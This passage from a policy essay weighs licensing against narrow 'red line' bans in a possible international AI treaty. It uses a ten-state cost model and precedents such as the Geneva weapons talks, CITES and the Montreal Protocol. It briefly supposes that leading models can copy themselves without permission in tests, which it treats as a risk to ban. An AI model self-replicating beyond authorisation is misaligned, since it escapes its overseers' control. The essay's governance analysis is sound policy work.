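Multiplying these estimates gives a rough idea of how benefits might offset duties. A treaty with specific obligations and assistance for all members would attract about a quarter more ratifications than a treaty with neither. If it also set up its own secretariat, which an international AI regulator would need, it would attract nearly a fifth fewer.

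The 648 per cent figure is probably too large to take literally. Negotiators may offer help to developing countries mainly in treaties that every country needs to join, which would have attracted many members anyway. The monitoring finding also needs caution, because Bernauer and colleagues recorded only whether a treaty had a monitoring provision, and they accept that many such provisions may have little force. Allowing foreign inspectors into an American or Chinese data centre would be a far more serious commitment than accepting a weak provision of that kind.

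### Ten imaginary states

An example with ten imaginary states and invented numbers can show how the number of duties affects membership. The most reluctant state tolerates a burden of 1, the next tolerates 2, and so on up to 10. Each state joins a treaty if the burden, minus any benefit, is no more than that state can tolerate. The example assumes that a treaty burdens every state equally.

| Treaty | Cost | Benefit | Net cost | States that join |
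|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban on autonomous weapons | 7 | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Two-tier weapons treaty | 4 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Narrow AI red line | 2 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Red line with licensing | 5 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Red line with licensing and a small benefit | 5 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Red line with licensing and a large benefit | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 |

Licensing adds 3 to the burden of the red line, so it attracts extra states only if it brings a benefit of more than 3. With a benefit of 2, two of the three states lost because of licensing return, but fewer states still support the treaty than support the red line alone.

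Some benefits exist only if enough states join. Suppose the benefit of 4 is assurance about rivals, which governments get only if at least eight states join. If they all expect the others to join, the net cost is 1 and everyone joins. If they expect most others to stay out, the cost remains 5, only six join, and nobody gets the assurance. Either expectation would prove correct, so identical treaties could end up with very different memberships.

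A treaty could avoid part of this problem by taking effect only after eight states had ratified it. A government could then ratify without fear of bearing the costs alone.

### Why Geneva is a poor guide

In the example, the second tier makes the weapons treaty easier for states to accept and the AI treaty harder, because the two treaties have different starting points. In Geneva, regulation replaced a full ban for weapons that armed forces already relied on, such as ship defences. If the AI treaty starts from a narrow red line, such as a ban on releasing models that copy themselves without permission, licensing only adds duties for models that the red line would not have covered.

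Supporters of AI red lines therefore cannot assume that licensing will widen support just because regulation appeared to do so in Geneva. The comparison works better when the original AI demand is broad. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the Ban Superintelligence Act, a bill in the US Congress that would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to issue permits for work on "advanced" AI. Unlike a complete pause on advanced AI, permits would give companies a legal way to continue, just as the two-tier approach let navies keep their guns.

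A red line may also be broader than it looks. If several leading models can already copy themselves in tests, the burden on the United States of banning that ability might be 7 rather than 2. Licensing such models under strict conditions would be much less burdensome, but the wider support would then come from weakening the red line.

The red line's low cost may also be misleading because it is partly due to nobody checking compliance. If inspections account for 2 of the 3 points that licensing adds, an enforceable red line would cost 4 and win seven states. Adding the rest of the licensing system would lose only one of those states. For anyone who wants a red line that works, this enforceable version is the right one to compare with licensing.

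### How licensing could attract states

The best argument for licensing is that permits and inspections could assure each government that its rivals were complying, much as chemical weapons inspections help to do.

Rules on oil tankers show how a permit can make a restriction easier to enforce. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, yet ships discharged three to thirty times the legal amount. New rules then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and ports could detain or turn away a ship without the right certificate. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000. Downs and colleagues cite research that found almost perfect compliance with the equipment rules.

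A licence for a large data centre would resemble the tanker certificate, because inspectors can find the building and count the chips. A licence that depended on a model's behaviour would be harder to enforce. The assurance argument is therefore stronger for licences to train large models than for licences to release them.

How quickly inspections catch cheating also matters. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in AI development between the United States and China, in which each country is tempted to advance secretly. It finds that an agreement between equally capable countries can hold only if a cheating country would need a lead of at least 6.89 months to gain a decisive advantage. The exact figure depends on the model's assumptions, but if the danger develops over months, an annual inspection would come too late.

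Fear of the technology could also make governments more willing to accept such checks. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) argues that states accepted costly and intrusive nuclear inspections because they believed nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. In the ten-state example, if greater fear led every state to tolerate a burden 2 units higher, eight states would join the red line with licensing instead of six, even without any benefit.

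Access to technology could persuade countries without frontier developers to join an AI treaty. Developing countries have asked for funding, computing power and training, and the environmental evidence suggests that such help can attract many members. The Montreal Protocol has specific obligations and enforcement, but it also has a fund that pays developing countries to replace harmful chemicals. The treaty could offer members cheap access to licensed models or a share of a regional computing centre.

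The same offer would be much harder to make to China, because China lacks the advanced chips that the United States is trying to withhold. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also said that Washington had curtailed China's remote access to chips. Better chips might win China's support for licensing, but offering them would make the deal harder for the United States to accept, because it regards its lead as a defence.

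Thompson and Verdier describe a more general form of this problem in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*. A single treaty offers every state the same incentives, however hard it is for that state to comply, so some incentives are wasted. Separate deals can suit each country better, but each one has to be negotiated. For AI, a general fund for poorer members and a separate agreement between the United States and China might be a workable compromise.

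Licensing might also reassure governments that want to develop AI and worry about how broadly a red line could be applied. Under a vague ban on self-improvement, for example, a government might not know whether its companies were allowed to use AI to write code for the next model. A licence would settle the question. This advantage would shrink if negotiators wrote the red lines clearly.

### How licensing could drive states away

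Delay would seriously hurt whichever country was ahead. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. If an American company had to wait three months for a licence and its Chinese rivals did not, it could lose more than 40 per cent of that lead. The lead might survive if both countries licensed their companies, but only if neither cheated. The case against licensing therefore depends partly on whether the promised assurance works.

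Governments would also have to agree on which models need a licence. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists problems with using training compute to decide. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024, outperformed many frontier models at coding but almost certainly fell below the compute threshold in a California bill that the governor vetoed that year. A fixed threshold can also later become too broad, as cheaper chips and larger training runs bring a growing number of ordinary models above it.

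Even measuring the compute is difficult. Regulators would have to decide, for instance, whether to count failed training runs or the computing used to generate artificial training data. Companies could arrange their work to stay just below the limit, and regulators might respond with intrusive audits. In an international treaty, each of these choices could favour one country's companies over another's, so governments would have reason to dispute them.

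Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large developers instead of particular models. The rules might cover companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research each year. At the time of their proposal, only five to ten American companies were working at the frontier, so a treaty using this test would place few direct duties on most countries. The test could miss a small company that found a much cheaper way to build a dangerous model.

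Domestic law could make licensing duties easier for the United States to accept. The Trump administration prefers voluntary cooperation, but Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators had drafted a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. If Congress passed such a law, American companies would already bear many of the duties that a treaty might require. The same treaty would then require less change from the United States, because a treaty's depth depends on what a state would have done anyway. China's existing checks on generative AI could have a similar effect, although China would still have to accept foreign inspectors.

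Licensing could also keep states in a treaty while weakening its red lines. A government under pressure to ban self-copying models could reply that its regulator already reviews them one by one. The regulator might then face a company that had spent billions of dollars on a finished model and had powerful supporters in government. If the regulator granted the licence, the red line would have little effect, even though everyone had followed the rules.

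In the ten-state example, the red line with licensing costs 5 and wins six states. If negotiators dropped the red line and kept the licensing, the cost would fall to 3 and eight states would join. They might be tempted to do so, since a campaign that judged success by the number of members would prefer the treaty without the ban. Downs and colleagues warn against a similar mistake with compliance. If every developer held a valid licence, the treaty would have a perfect compliance record, but that would not show whether it had stopped anything dangerous.

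### Why the number of states can mislead

The Montreal Protocol had only 29 member states and the European Community when it took effect in 1989, but Gilligan notes that these members accounted for 82 per cent of world consumption of the chemicals it limited. A treaty with twice as many members could have achieved far less if the main consumers had stayed out.

Frontier AI is concentrated in even fewer places. Scher and colleagues regard the United States and China as the main parties any agreement needs. They would start with those two on its governing council and limit how many parties have decision-making power, so that it could respond quickly. They would add other powerful states or those with special leverage over AI development, which might include the countries that make advanced chips or the machines to produce them.

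Suppose only two of the ten states in the example have frontier developers. Those two tolerate costs of 3 and 4, and licensing adds 3 to their costs but nothing to anyone else's. Nine states, including those two, would accept the bare red line. Seven would accept it with licensing, which is one more than in the original example, but the two that drop out would be the only ones able to break the red line.

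The United States and China seem to prefer narrow limits with few added obligations, judging by what they have agreed so far. Bessent said in November 2026, according to AsiaOne, that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The report mentions other safeguards but no inspections or licences. Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", which may explain why it was possible. Neither country had to slow its companies or reveal what its armed forces were building.

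The United States and China have dealt with safety duties separately and more cautiously. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they agreed in September to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that they expected to exchange methods for testing models before release and had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Shared testing methods could eventually support a licensing system, but for now they don't require any company to wait for permission. Trump also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

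### Drafting safeguards

If negotiators include licensing, they can write the treaty so that a licence cannot override a red line. Each of the four safeguards below has a precedent, but none protects a red line during the negotiations themselves. It was at that stage that negotiators dropped bans on unpredictable weapons and on making or selling unlawful weapons from the Geneva text.

| Safeguard | Treaty that uses it | Members | United States, Russia and China |
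|---|---|---|---|
| Separate protocols | Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | 128 in March 2025, of which 111 had accepted the laser protocol | All joined |
| No reservations | Chemical Weapons Convention | 193 | All joined |
| No reservations | Ottawa treaty on landmines | 162 | None joined |
| No licence for a prohibited act | Arms Trade Treaty | More than 110 | Only China joined |
| Review that can turn a permit into a ban | Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) | More than 180 | All joined |

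These figures show that three of the four safeguards are compatible with membership by all three powers. They cannot show how much each safeguard reduced membership, because the treaties differ in many other ways.

**Separate protocols** would let a government accept the red lines without accepting licensing. A state that joins the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons must accept at least two of its protocols but may refuse the others. An AI treaty could put its red lines in the main text and licensing in a protocol. In the ten-state example, nine states would then join the treaty and six of them would also accept the protocol.

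Negotiators could also leave the protocol until later. Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that large groups find it hard to make a deep first trade agreement, but that the same trade-off should not affect follow-up agreements. Separating the protocol from the red lines would weaken assurance that states comply, because three of the nine would escape inspection. A government that would give up dangerous AI only if its rivals were inspected might then refuse the red lines as well.

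A ban on reservations would stop a state from joining the treaty while exempting itself from a red line. Its effect on participation depends on whether an important state badly wants an exemption. The United States stayed out of the Ottawa treaty after other governments refused it an exception for mines in Korea. The Chemical Weapons Convention also forbids reservations to its articles, yet nearly every state has joined.

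A clause forbidding reservations cannot stop a state from making exceptions at home. The US Congress, for example, passed a law that lets the president refuse a chemical weapons inspection on national security grounds. An AI treaty might be easiest for states to accept if it forbade reservations to the red lines but allowed them on licensing duties, where a government could ask for more time or a different testing method without permitting anything dangerous.

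**A clause that no licence can authorise a prohibited act** would most directly address the risk that licensing replaces the red lines. The Arms Trade Treaty has such a clause, under which a government may not approve an arms export if it knows, for example, that the weapons would be used for genocide. If an export passes this test, officials weigh the risks and decide whether to grant a licence. The United States signed the treaty in 2013 and announced in 2019 that it would not join, but its objections went well beyond this clause.

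The clause should add little burden to an AI treaty, because a government that accepts a red line has already agreed not to license what the red line forbids. A government that objected would reveal that it hoped to make exceptions. The weak point is the word "knows", because a regulator that never tested whether a model could copy itself could honestly say that it did not know. The clause would therefore need a duty to test, which would bring back some of the burden of licensing.

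**A review that can move items into the prohibited tier** would help a treaty keep up with the technology. CITES is a close precedent because it combines permits with bans. It allows trade in some threatened species if the exporter has a permit, but generally bans commercial trade in the most endangered wild species. A two-thirds majority can move a species from the permit list to the stricter one. Members did this for African elephants in 1989, after poachers killed huge numbers for their ivory.

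Several southern African countries then used their right to opt out of the elephant decision. That right probably makes CITES easier to join, since no member has to accept a ban it strongly opposes. The same right would be dangerous in an AI treaty, because the country with the most advanced models could exempt itself from a new red line just when the line began to matter.

AI might also need more frequent reviews than wildlife does. Scholefield and colleagues describe one proposal for yearly meetings to review compute thresholds and another for revisions as often as every couple of months. Few parliaments could approve changes that quickly, so governments would have to give officials or experts the power to make them. Finke expects governments to see a binding expert council as a limit on their sovereignty and to be less likely to join.

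A right to withdraw could make that power easier to accept. Finke recommends four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, partly because a developer had built a frontier data centre in about that time. The other members could then respond before the departing state finished a new one. They would have much less warning if the state had built one under licence before giving notice.
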